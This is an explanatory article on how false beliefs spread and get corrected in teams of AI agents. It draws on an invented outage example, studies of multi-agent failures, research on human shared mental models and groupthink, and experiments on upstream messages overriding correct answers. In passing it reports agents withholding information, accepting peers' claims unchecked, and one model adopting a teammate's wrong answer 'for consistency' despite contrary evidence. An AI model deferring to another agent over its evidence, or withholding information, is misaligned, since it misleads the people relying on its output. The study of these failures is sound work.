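# How false beliefs spread and get corrected in organizations of AI agents

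## What it means for a group of AI agents to hold a false belief

A group of AI agents holds a false belief, roughly, when most of its agents treat a false claim as settled and keep doing so. An agent is a language model with instructions, tools and a goal. It reads some text, produces an output such as a message or a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes. In an organization, agents work on a common task by sending each other messages, editing the same files and building on each other's results.

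These groups range from a handful of agents to very large numbers. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that ran on one Anthropic model, worked from a shared database and reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a computer can check line by line. Results also depend on how people organize the agents. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports how OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol did on 23 hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a team that worked in phases, exploring alternatives and checking each promising answer, solved 78%. These figures are rough because there were only 23 problems, but the gap is large. The simplest setup tended to get stuck on one line of reasoning, and the paper reports that groupthink, a concept from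 the study of human organizations, applies to AI agents too.

### Contexts, handoffs and common arrangements

An agent's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output: its instructions, incoming messages, the files it has opened, and the results its tools returned. The model also has general knowledge from its training, but its only information about the case at hand is in the context. A handoff happens when one agent's output becomes part of another agent's context, whether through a direct message or through a note in a file that the other agent opens later.

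The designers of a system decide how much information one agent passes to another at a handoff. OpenAI's developer guide *Handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, to mean that one agent passes control of a conversation to another. By default the new agent sees the entire earlier conversation, but a developer can set a filter that, for instance, removes all tool calls. That filter keeps the earlier agent's statements but removes the record of the searches behind them. In teams of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each new teammate receives the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead agent, but not the lead's conversation history, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. The teammate therefore learns of a doubt the lead noted earlier only if the lead includes it in the prompt.

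In a pipeline, one of three common arrangements, each agent works on what the previous one produced. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents with standing roles of this sort in maintaining a codebase. They triage feedback, plan, write code, review changes and report status, while people set the goals and review the output.

A coordinator with workers is the usual choice for research tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that devises a strategy and launches several sub-agents to search in parallel. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends a similar pattern when one manager should combine the specialists' work and stay responsible for the final answer. In an open discussion, all the agents instead read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

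Real systems mix these. A Claude Code team has a lead and a shared task list, but its members can write to each other directly through mailbox files. Many groups also keep shared documents. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports a talk by the developer Clement Pang, who found that agents with a shared space outside their contexts start using it for specifications, logs and research. A claim in such a document can outlast the context of the agent that wrote it.

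### An invented example: the outage

In this invented case, an online shop's checkout stops working, and five agents, all copies of one model, look for the cause. A coordinator assigns the work, keeps a shared file of incident notes and writes the final report. Each of the other four reads one source.

| Agent | Source | What the source shows |
|---|---|---|
| Log agent | Server logs, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) | First errors at 13:05 UTC, which is 14:05 local time |
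| Deployment agent | Record of software changes, in local time | New payment settings went live at 14:00 |
| Database agent | Database activity, in local time | A routine backup began at 13:00 |
| Support agent | Customer complaints, in local time | The first complaint arrived at 14:07 |

The new payment settings caused the outage. But the log agent overlooks the line at the top of the log that gives the time zone, and reports that the outage began at 13:05 local time, an hour too early. The coordinator copies this into the incident notes. The deployment agent reads the notes and rules out the payment settings as the cause, since a change at 14:00 cannot cause a failure at 13:05. The database agent reads the same notes and suggests that the backup caused the outage, because it began five minutes before the supposed start. Both inferences are sensible given the wrong time. The support agent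 knows that no customer complained during the first hour of the supposed outage, which should raise doubts, but it was assigned to count complaints and reports only the count.

### Belief, defined by what an agent's output depends on

A functional definition of belief is enough for studying errors in groups of agents: an agent has adopted a claim if its output entails the claim or would fail without it. This definition leaves open the disputed question of whether language models believe things in the way that people do.

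Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, make this precise. They begin with an "atomic falsehood", a minimal statement that is incorrect by the standard against which the task is judged. They distinguish two kinds, which can overlap:

- A factuality error contradicts an external reference, such as the correct answers in a dataset or a verified tool output.
- A faithfulness error contradicts the agent's own evidence, or has no support in it. That evidence includes instructions, incoming messages, tool results and documents. The category applies only where the task requires the agent to work from this evidence, or where the agent attributes the claim to it.

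When the log agent says the log records a start at 13:05 local time, it commits both errors, because its statement is false and also contradicts the log, which gives the time zone. When the database agent repeats the time from the incident notes, it commits only a factuality error, because its statement is false but agrees with everything in its context. A checker that compared the database agent's output with that context would therefore find no error.

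Xie and colleagues define two ways an agent can adopt a false claim. In direct entailment, the agent's output logically implies the claim, as when the coordinator's notes give the start as 13:05. In implicit reliance, the output's conclusion or action would no longer hold if the claim were negated or removed from the context. For example, the deployment agent may write only that the payment settings are not to blame. A text search of that message for "13:05" would find nothing, but its conclusion depends entirely on the wrong time. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

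Implicit reliance is harder to judge than entailment, because someone has to work out what would follow without the claim. This test can also miss reliance. If the deployment agent had a second, independent reason to clear the payment settings, it would reach the same conclusion without the false time, so the test would not show that it had used the false time too.

To move from one agent to the group, Xie and colleagues define *s*ᵢ(*t*) as the probability that agent *i* has adopted the falsehood at round *t*. Coverage is the mean of these probabilities across all *n* agents:

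*S*(*t*) = (*s*₁(*t*) + *s*₂(*t*) + … + *s*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

A single run shows only whether each agent adopted the false belief, so researchers estimate the probabilities from repeated runs or many tasks. Suppose someone runs the outage investigation 100 times, starting from the misreading. By the third round, the log agent has adopted the wrong time in all 100 runs, the coordinator in 90, the deployment and database agents in 80 each, and the support agent in 50. Coverage is then (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.8.

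The system has reached false consensus when coverage rises above a threshold, *τ*, and stays there for a set number of consecutive rounds. The duration requirement distinguishes an entrenched error from one that the agents entertain briefly and drop. Researchers choose both the threshold and the number of rounds, so a report of false consensus is hard to interpret without them. Xie and colleagues also give equations for how coverage grows from round to round.

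Coverage is an average, so the same value can describe different situations. A value of 0.8 might mean that four of the five agents adopt the wrong time in every run, or that all five adopt it in 80 runs out of 100 and none does in the other 20. A dissenter who might correct the rest is present in every run of the first situation but in no run of the second. Telling the two apart requires the results of individual runs.

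Counting adopted falsehoods also misses one kind of group error. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes teams that fail even though every agent in them is right. In the outage, two agents might each correctly observe that one spare server is free, then assign it to different repairs. Neither has adopted a false claim about what it saw, but their combined plan fails. In the studies the paper reports, varying how the models ran did not remove such failures, but making part of the system responsible for the missing information did.

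### How agents differ from human colleagues

The members of an agent group are often copies of one model. According to Anthropic, a teammate in Claude Code runs on the lead's current model unless the user, a role definition or a setting specifies another. If five engineers read the same log and agree on a start time, their agreement is fairly good evidence, but agreement among five copies of one model can be much weaker evidence because the copies may misread the log in the same way.

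Agents also lack the background that people carry from one task to the next. An engineer might remember last month's outage, or happen to have bought something from the shop at half past one, but the database agent has no such background. If the incident notes are the only text in its context that mentions a start time, nothing there can contradict them. This isolation can also help. In Wroblewski's notes, Pang observes that code reviewers who never saw the discussion behind a change regularly spot an option the original agent had not considered. That is a practitioner's impression and not a measurement, but it fits the outage, since an agent that had never read the incident notes would have had no reason to rule out the payment settings.

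A false belief can also spread quickly among agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents can work for longer than people and take in large amounts of information at once, but are prone to confabulation, the production of plausible statements without a basis. It warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound across many. This could happen through restatement. Within minutes, the wrong start time can appear in the log agent's message, the incident notes, the database agent's theory and the draft report, each time in slightly different words. Someone who later sees that the four documents agree may not notice that they all go back to one misreading.

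Software can label where a message comes from. Claude Code, for example, marks a message from another Claude session as coming from that session and not from the user, and in one of its modes it treats an approval relayed by another agent as untrusted. These rules govern who may authorize an action, but they do not establish whether a claim in a message is true, such as the claim that the outage began at 13:05.

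### What studies of failed runs have found

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces, or complete records of runs, from seven open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The resulting taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure, and a language model assigned most of the labels. Six of the 14 concern what happens between agents, and together they make up about 32% of the labeled failures:

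| Failure between agents | Share of all labeled failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action does not match its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent proceeds without asking for clarification it needs | 6.8% |
| A conversation restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information | 0.85% |

The 14 shares add up to about 100%, so they describe the mix of failures, not the chance that a given run contains one. The 32% total for the six categories is also not an estimate of how often false beliefs spread. None of the six is "accepted a false claim from another agent", and the largest can occur in an agent that works alone. Without that category, the total drops to about 19%. The taxonomy puts missing and faulty checks, which might well let a false claim survive, in a separate group.

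The study is also dated. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 family, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, and it left out closed systems such as the commercial agent Manus. It does not cover current coding agents or teams on the scale of the Fermat project. The categories may well apply to those systems, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor, all with 2026 models, in more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. They found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a computation, but they accepted statements about files, websites and access without checking them. One lead agent accepted website text that a peer had quoted and noted in its answer that four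 outlets agreed, though it had opened none of them. Agents checked such claims only where the rules of the exchange forced them to.

Unlike a single team, the agents in these runs acted for separate people or organizations and kept private files. Still, roughly three quarters of the scenarios were cooperative, so conflicting interests cannot explain the whole result. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied on automated tagging, which may have missed some checks, and they make claims about which failures occur but not about how often they occur.

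*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies a taxonomy of failures in open discussion to 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. Most of the debates were among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Failures of recovery or correction occurred in 94.9% of the debates, and failures of consensus or decision in 83.4%. The 94.9% figure is largely to be expected, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer has, almost by definition, not recovered.

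The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Labelers who were not told how each debate had ended still found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. A wrong framing persisted through the discussion in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and premature consensus occurred in 71% and 20%, respectively.

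## What human teams gain and lose by thinking alike

Research on human teams has found fairly consistently that teams do better when their members think alike. These studies mostly measure whether members understand their work in similar ways, which is different from settling on the same answer too early. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues examined, such premature consensus was much more common in groups that ended with a wrong answer.

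### Shared mental models

A mental model is a person's organized knowledge of how something works, which they use to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. In 1990, Cannon-Bowers and Salas extended the idea to teams. According to DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), they had noticed that expert teams can often coordinate without communicating. They attributed this to a shared mental model, an overlap in how members understand the task, the tools and each other.

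Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed in 1993 that a team is most likely to be effective when its members share four models. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, summarize them:

- The equipment model covers the tools and technology that the team uses.
- The task model covers procedures, strategies, conditions in the environment and what to do when they change.
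- The team interaction model covers responsibilities, norms and the ways in which members work together.
- The team model covers what each teammate knows, does well and does badly.

Suppose five human engineers were dealing with the checkout outage. The one who reverses the payment settings expects the database engineer to hold off any restart until the change is complete, because both know the procedure and who is responsible for each step. Both also know that the monitoring screen lags by two minutes, so neither assumes the fix has failed when the first reading is flat. And if the newest colleague has never restarted a server, someone will help without being asked. In each case the engineers predict correctly and don't need to send a message. According to the theory, this helps most when work is urgent and leaves little time to talk.

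### How researchers measure the overlap

Lim and Klein studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a sergeant. Ten weeks after the teams formed, the soldiers received 14 statements about equipment, procedures and tasks, such as "Team members are cross-trained to carry out other members' tasks." They rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how closely related the statements were in each of the 91 possible pairs. They then did the same with 14 statements about teamwork.

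A program called Pathfinder turned each soldier's ratings into a network of linked statements. It treats closely related statements as a short distance apart, and it keeps a direct link only if no detour is shorter. If A is 1 unit from B and B is 3 units from C, the detour from A to C is 4 units long, so Pathfinder drops a direct link of 5 units. The similarity of two soldiers' networks is then

similarity = *X* / (*T* − *X*)

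where *X* is the number of links the networks have in common and *T* is the number of links in the two networks added together. Subtracting *X* ensures that each common link counts only once. If one network has four links and the other has three of the same four, their similarity is 3 / (7 − 3) = 0.75. A team's similarity score is the average over all pairs of members.

Lim and Klein measured accuracy by comparing each soldier's network with the averaged model of three army captains. This shows how close the soldiers were to expert opinion, which is not quite the same as being right. The captains' networks overlapped with one another by 0.71 for tasks and only 0.59 for teamwork.

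Other researchers ask people to sort cards, place actions on a map or fill in a questionnaire, and the results depend partly on the method. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 23 studies to see how similarity relates to team process, which includes planning, coordinating and backing each other up. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Similarity correlated with process at 0.31 in studies that used Pathfinder, 0.17 in those that used card sorting or concept maps, and about zero in those that used questionnaires. Only three samples used Pathfinder, so its higher correlation is tentative. Teams with more similar mental models tended to perform better whichever method researchers used.

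Such scores describe how people organize general knowledge about their work and contain almost no information about what they believe in a particular case. Five engineers could have nearly identical networks and disagree about when the outage began, or have very different networks and all believe it began at 13:05.

### How strongly shared knowledge goes with performance

The broadest estimates come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) updated the 2010 analysis of the same name and roughly doubled the number of studies, to 128. It reports a total of 4,943 teams, but its table for performance alone adds up to 7,775, perhaps because some teams are counted more than once.

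"Team cognition" here includes both similar knowledge and complementary knowledge, where members know different things that fit together. After correction for unreliable measurement, team cognition correlated with performance at 0.35 and with team process at 0.38, up from raw correlations of 0.30 and 0.32. A correlation of 0.35 means that team cognition is associated with about 12% of the variation in performance, which is substantial for research on teams. The link varies by setting, and an estimated 80% of true correlations with performance fall between 0.16 and 0.55.

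The split between similar and complementary knowledge is less stable than the overall result:

| Corrected correlation | Performance, 2010 | Performance, 2017 | Process, 2010 | Process, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar or accurate knowledge | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Complementary knowledge | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Complementary knowledge had the stronger link with performance in the 2010 analysis, but similar knowledge did in the 2017 one. The newer database includes the older studies, so the added ones presumably found a much weaker link for complementary knowledge. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that modern teams are more specialized and dispersed, and so depend more on a common understanding. They did not test this, and the same group's follow-up, *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021), gives it little support. It found that team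 cognition had a weaker link with performance when members worked at different times (0.22) than when they worked at the same time (0.36). This is weak evidence too, because the lower figure comes from only six correlations. The ranking of the two kinds of knowledge is too unsettled to base a team's design on.

The category of similar knowledge also covers both agreement among members and agreement with experts, so the 2017 figure of 0.39 does not show the benefit of agreement among members alone. The 2010 analysis separated the two and found correlations with performance of 0.30 for similarity and 0.34 for accuracy.

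### Why these correlations do not show cause

Shared understanding may improve teamwork, but good teamwork also produces shared understanding, since people who plan and talk together come to see the work in similar ways. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus treat the influence as running in both directions. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) reports that, among 56 pairs of students, those with more similar mental models later did better in a flight-combat simulation. The researchers measured similarity before the later missions, so performance in those missions cannot have caused it. But they did not assign the mental models, so more able or more motivated pairs might have scored higher on both similarity and performance.

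Leadership and training can create the same problem. In the Singapore study, a team's battalion accounted for 29% of the variation in performance. The three battalions had different commanders, trainers and assessors. Lim and Klein could adjust for these differences, but researchers who can't may attribute the effects of a good commander to shared mental models.

Raters can also inflate the link between team cognition and performance, because an assessor who sees a team working smoothly may give it higher marks for results as well. In the 2010 meta-analysis, team cognition correlated with ratings of performance at 0.44 and with objective measures at 0.31. In the most common questionnaire about complementary knowledge, members report how well they coordinate, which is itself part of team process. Some of the correlation between complementary knowledge and team process may therefore come from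 measuring coordination twice. That correlation was 0.49 in experiments and 0.78 in other studies.

Shared models probably do more for teams than help members anticipate each other's moves. If they helped only by replacing communication, they should matter most in action teams, such as military crews, which work under time pressure. Their correlation with team process fits this prediction, at 0.33 in action teams and 0.15 in decision-making teams. But the 2010 analysis found that their correlation with performance was lowest in action teams, at 0.25, compared with 0.40 in decision-making teams and 0.52 in project teams.

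### Agreement is not accuracy

If all members of a team have accurate mental models, their models must also be similar, because they all match the same standard. But similar models can also be wrong. Members can agree on the wrong priorities and then pursue them with very little friction.

Three weeks after measuring the soldiers' models, Lim and Klein obtained ratings of how efficiently and how well each team carried out six tasks on a jungle course, such as laying an ambush and evacuating the injured. Similarity of task models correlated with performance at 0.29, and accuracy at 0.42. For teamwork models, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.23. After adjustment for battalion, the similarity and accuracy of task models together explained a further 19% of the variation in performance, and each contributed separately. In a separate analysis, the teamwork models explained 10%, but their similarity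 fell just short of the usual threshold for significance when accuracy was included (*p* = 0.06), even though the study used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass.

Lim and Klein had expected similarity to help more in teams with accurate models, but they found no such interaction. They point out that interactions are hard to detect, especially with 71 teams. The sample may also have been unsuited to the question. The average similarity score was about 0.20, most teams were close to that average, and more similar teams tended to be more accurate. Probably few teams, if any, had members who strongly agreed on a bad model, and an interaction would be easiest to see in those teams.

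*Scaling the quality of teammates' mental models* (Mathieu, Heffner and Goodwin, 2005) found a different pattern in 70 student teams on a flight simulator. Teams with similar task models performed better, partly through better team process, but similar teamwork models had no significant effect of their own. Lim and Klein report that the quality of the models did not predict performance on its own either, but that the best teams had teamwork models that were both shared and of high quality. The Singapore study tested for this interaction between similarity and quality and did not find it.

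Two earlier studies that Lim and Klein cite also disagree about whether the accuracy of a team's model predicts its performance. Marks and colleagues (2000) found that it did, while Webber and colleagues (2000) found no significant relationship. One reason may be that a task can often be done well in several ways, which Mathieu and colleagues call equifinality, so a team whose model differs from one expert's won't necessarily perform worse.

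These null results concern how closely people's general understanding of their work matches an expert's. None of the studies planted a specific false belief to see what would happen, so they don't show that a team can be wrong about facts without harm. In the outage, a single wrong time is enough to make the agents rule out the real cause, even if they understand the procedure for finding it well.

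### Transactive memory, or knowing who knows what

In a transactive memory system, team members divide up knowledge and each keeps track of what the others know. If one member of a sales team collected the latest profit figures, the others only need to remember whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea in the 1980s, and Moreland and colleagues later used it to explain why teams that trained together outperformed teams whose members had trained individually. That comparison is stronger evidence of cause than a survey, but training together can also build trust and common habits, which may explain some of the difference.

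Researchers usually look at three features of such a system: how far members specialize, how much they trust each other's expertise, and how smoothly they coordinate what they know. When the system works, one member learns a fact and becomes responsible for it, and the others note this and go to that person when the fact becomes relevant. If any step fails, the team can end up without the fact even though one member has it. Human groups often fail to discuss what only one member knows.

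The arrangement helps a group with limited attention because nobody has to read everything. But there may be no second person who can notice a mistake. If the log specialist misreads the log, colleagues who trust the specialist and have never opened the log have no reason to object. A team can reduce this risk by giving a few important facts to two people, though this duplicates some work.

In the outage, the coordinator had assigned the sources, so it knew which agent to ask for the time of the first complaint, but it never asked. Knowing who knows what helps a team little unless its members use that knowledge when a claim needs checking.

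### Groupthink

The best-known account of what goes wrong when people think alike is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971. Janis wanted to explain why capable advisers made disastrous decisions, such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He proposed that members of a close-knit group under stress seek agreement and stop examining their plans critically. He contrasted these failures with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

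In the model described in *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), cohesion is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. The other conditions are faults in the group's structure and a stressful situation. Structural faults include isolation from outsiders, a leader who is not impartial, a lack of methodical procedures, and members with similar backgrounds and ideologies. Stress can come from an outside threat with little hope of finding a better option than the leader's, or from recent failures that have lowered the group's confidence.

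These conditions lead to eight symptoms:

- an illusion of invulnerability
- rationalizations that explain away warnings
- belief in the group's own morality
- stereotyped views of opponents
- pressure on dissenters
- self-censorship
- an illusion of unanimity
- "mindguards", members who take it upon themselves to keep unwelcome information from the group

The group then considers few alternatives, ignores new information about risks, makes little use of experts and prepares no fallback plan. Janis's remedies mainly address the structural faults. He recommends, for example, that leaders hold back their own preferences at the start, and that the group bring in outsiders and have someone argue against the favored plan.

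#### What the evidence supports

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the historical case studies and 11 laboratory studies of groupthink. Both kinds of study gave little support to the role of cohesion, the condition at the center of the theory. Tetlock and colleagues analyzed ten political decisions and found only a weak link between cohesion and the tendency to seek agreement. Esser also cites a meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies that found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. In some experiments, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

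The evidence on leadership is much better. In several experiments, groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions. In one, by Leana, leaders who stated a preference early tended to get their way, although members privately agreed less with the choice. So a group can appear united behind a conclusion that many of its members doubt.

Esser also finds some support for the importance of procedures. The jury in the drug trial of the carmaker John DeLorean met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms, and the researchers who studied it credit its methodical work. This is only one case, but it agrees with most laboratory work on procedures.

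The theory has been hard to test as a whole. Most experiments examined only a few conditions and symptoms, and the symptoms are hard to measure. On one commercial questionnaire, answers to items meant to measure the same symptom barely correlated. Esser takes this as a sign that either the questionnaire is poor or the eight symptoms are not distinct.

#### Critics and defenders

Janis held that a case of groupthink should show practically all the symptoms, together with the conditions and the consequences, and critics argue that his theory fails by that standard. Aldag reports that when Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in 2000, only two received significant support, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. Aldag also objects that people use the word "groupthink" in four different ways. It can mean too much pressure to agree, Janis's full sequence, a cluster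 of faults that cohesion causes, or whatever a group did before a bad outcome. Psychologists had described the pressure to agree long before 1971, and defining groupthink by a bad outcome is circular.

Defenders reply that groupthink is more like a medical syndrome, which a doctor can diagnose even when some symptoms are missing. A group without an opponent, for example, has nobody to stereotype. Some also argue that the experiments never created real cohesion, because telling strangers that they are compatible does not make them feel like a group. Esser concluded that it was too early to accept or reject the theory, and that its main value had been to suggest ideas for others to test.

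The objection about cohesion is reasonable, but the syndrome defense leaves so many conditions and symptoms to choose from that almost any failed decision will show a few of them, particularly to someone who already knows how it turned out. Most of the historical cases were also chosen because they were failures. The theory as a whole therefore has little support, but its claims about leaders and, less firmly, about procedures hold up fairly well on their own.

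Lattimer and colleagues apply the concept of groupthink to AI agents that got stuck on one line of reasoning. Their observation fits the loosest meaning of the term, too much agreement too early, but it is not evidence for Janis's explanation, which depends on stress and attachment to a group. If the agents agreed only because copies of one model make the same mistakes, remedies for social pressure would do little to help.

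### Sharing roles without sharing conclusions

These findings suggest that a shared understanding of the work and the team affects a group differently from a shared conclusion about the case in front of it. Members can have the same goals, understand each other's roles and know who knows what, and still reach their own conclusions. The evidence that thinking alike helps comes mostly from measures of how people understand their work and their teammates. The best-supported part of groupthink research concerns leaders who tell the group their conclusions too soon. The difference in effects is inferred from these separate lines of research. None of the studies described here varied one kind of sharing while holding the other fixed, and none involved AI agents.

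If the inference is right, the coordinator in the outage should have told every agent the aim of the investigation, the time zone to use and which agent had which source. It should have held back the claim that the outage began at 13:05 until each agent had reported the first sign of trouble in its own source. The log agent would then have reported 13:05 and the support agent 14:07, and a gap of an hour would have been hard to overlook.

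The line between the two is not always clear. An instruction to "find out what failed at 13:05" looks like an assignment of roles but contains the false claim. Agents also cannot keep their conclusions separate indefinitely, because once repairs begin, an agent that blames the backup and another that blames the payment settings could easily undo each other's work.

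## How an error passes from one agent to the next

An error spreads when one agent writes down a false claim and another builds on it. In the outage, the log agent passed on a false start time without explaining how it had arrived at the figure, and the deployment agent built on it.

### What a handoff leaves out

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how uncertainty is lost when one agent hands work to another. The first agent makes an uncertain decision and passes on only the decision, in a tidy form such as a completed field or a fluent sentence. The next agent then trusts it more than it should. Suppose the log agent had thought local time and UTC about equally likely. It would still have had to enter one time in the notes, and the entry would have looked the same as one it was sure of.

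In their experiments, receiving agents were less overconfident when the sender included a signal of its uncertainty with the decision. *LProp* (2026) points out, though, that a confidence score alone does not convey the alternatives behind it. A message of "13:05, 50% sure" gives the deployment agent a reason for caution. If the message is instead "13:05 if the log uses local time, 14:05 if it uses UTC", the agent also knows to check which time zone the log uses.

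Neither version would have helped in the actual outage, because the log agent overlooked the time zone and had no doubt to report. When the sender is confidently wrong, only the receiver can catch the error, and it needs its own evidence to do so.

### When a wrong message replaces a right answer

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well receivers use such evidence. A sender drafts an answer to a question and explains its reasoning. A receiver then gets the question, the draft and good evidence, such as the passages that contain the answer, and gives the final answer. The researchers changed only the sender's message. They hid it, showed it as written, or showed it with the conclusion reversed, so that a right answer became wrong or a wrong one right.

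The study tested five models as receivers on each of five benchmarks, giving 25 combinations. BIRD tests writing database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA contain questions that require facts from several passages. A receiver counted as able to solve an item alone if it was right in at least two of three runs without the message.

An override occurs when an agent that answers correctly alone gives a wrong answer after reading a message. Receivers could solve 2,667 items alone, counting each receiver separately, but got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong when they saw the sender's message. The override rate ranged from 1.5% to 32% and was highest for the model Kimi K2.6 on database queries.

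The 11.1% understates the effect of a wrong message, because the sender was right on many of the 2,667 items. One follow-up test used only HotpotQA questions that the receiver could solve and the sender had got wrong. After reading the sender's message, GPT-4o mini answered 17 of 64 such questions wrong, DeepSeek-V3.2 10 of 64, and Kimi 3 of 70.

Receivers mostly copied the error. Gong and colleagues audited 82 overrides, and in 77 of them (94%) the receiver's final answer matched the sender's wrong answer. If the messages had merely confused the receivers, their wrong answers would have been more varied.

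Messages also helped: of the 53 2WikiMultihopQA questions that GPT-4o mini got wrong alone, it got 29 right with the message. When receivers had their own evidence, help and harm almost canceled out, and accuracy changed by an average of −0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3). Someone who looked only at average accuracy might miss both effects.

The reversed messages show most directly that receivers follow the content. These are average scores out of 100 on HotpotQA:

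| Sender's original answer | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (100 questions) | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| Wrong (100 questions) | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |

The evidence was the same in every column. Reversing a right conclusion made the receiver score far lower than it did with no message, and correcting a wrong conclusion raised its score. Both effects went in the same direction in all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark that the researchers tested this way.

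A full reversal also rewrites much of the reasoning, so the researchers tried a smaller edit that changed only the final answer and at most one sentence. This edit produced a significant number of overrides in four of nine combinations. DeepSeek switched answers on 13 of 51 LBMusique questions but on none of 38 database queries. The stated conclusion therefore has some influence by itself, at least on some models and tasks, and supporting reasons seem to add to it.

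Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, also found that messages influenced later agents more when they included reasons. Their agents judged whether Taiwanese officials should be recalled from office, on a scale from −1 to +1. When the first agent had read slanted comments, its full message moved later agents by an average of 0.097 from what they concluded on their own evidence. A message with only a verdict and a confidence score moved them by 0.021. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the argument's quality, because the written reasons could also state a verdict in words.

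### Testing other explanations

A receiver might follow a message out of deference to a teammate. To test this, Gong and colleagues labeled the same text as a teammate's message, as the output of an unverified tool, or not at all. On the 64 HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini made 17 overrides with the teammate label, 16 with the tool label and 18 with no label, compared with one when the message was hidden. It still made 16 when told that the evidence took precedence. The label seems to have mattered little here, although pressure from several agents at once may work differently.

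The order of events did not explain the result either, because receivers that answered from the evidence before seeing the message still switched to the sender's wrong answer. By collecting independent reports before sharing a conclusion, the coordinator in the outage could put the disagreement on record, but an agent that had already reported the right time might still abandon it later.

Reviewing an answer might change it at random, whatever the message says. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o mini review its answers once with the message and once with a neutral placeholder. Of the HotpotQA questions the sender got wrong, GPT-4o mini answered 34 correctly with the placeholder but incorrectly with the message, and five correctly with the message but incorrectly with the placeholder. Changes in answer format explained some, but not all, of the apparent harm under automatic scoring.

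Asking the receiver to reason step by step was not a reliable defense. On HotpotQA, it made no significant difference for any of four models. On LBMusique, Kimi's overrides fell from 14 of 15 eligible questions to 10 of 18, which is still more than half.

For 59 of 60 reasoning traces from DeepSeek and Kimi, two annotators agreed that the receiving model had cited relevant evidence and then followed the sender anyway. In one case, the question was whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is from the United States. DeepSeek noted that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, wrote that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and chose Wang too "for consistency". Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so these traces do not establish why it switched.

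Reasoning may protect a model better against its own mistakes than against those from other sources. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes work by Sinha and colleagues in which errors in a model's own history led to further errors, and a thinking mode removed the effect. But that work used a different task, and a thinking mode differs from an instruction to reason step by step, so the source of the error may not explain the contrast.

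GPT-4o mini, the main sender and receiver in these experiments, is also a small and old model by late 2026 standards. Stronger senders made fewer errors and so caused fewer overrides, but every sender tested still caused some. All the tasks had short, checkable answers, so the results may not carry over to open-ended work.

### When deleting a message pays

Gong and colleagues next took questions where they knew the sender was wrong and tried to undo the damage by adding different warnings to the message. The most effective warning named the wrong answer and the evidence it conflicted with. A general warning that the message might contain errors helped less, and a warning about a made-up error did not help. But whoever writes such a specific warning must already have found the error.

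Deleting the message requires less knowledge, since a checker only has to suspect that the answer is wrong, but it is also riskier. On BIRD, deletion raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points when the sender was wrong and lowered it by 20.7 points when the sender was right. Whether deletion improves accuracy overall therefore depends on the checker's precision, the share of flagged messages that are wrong.

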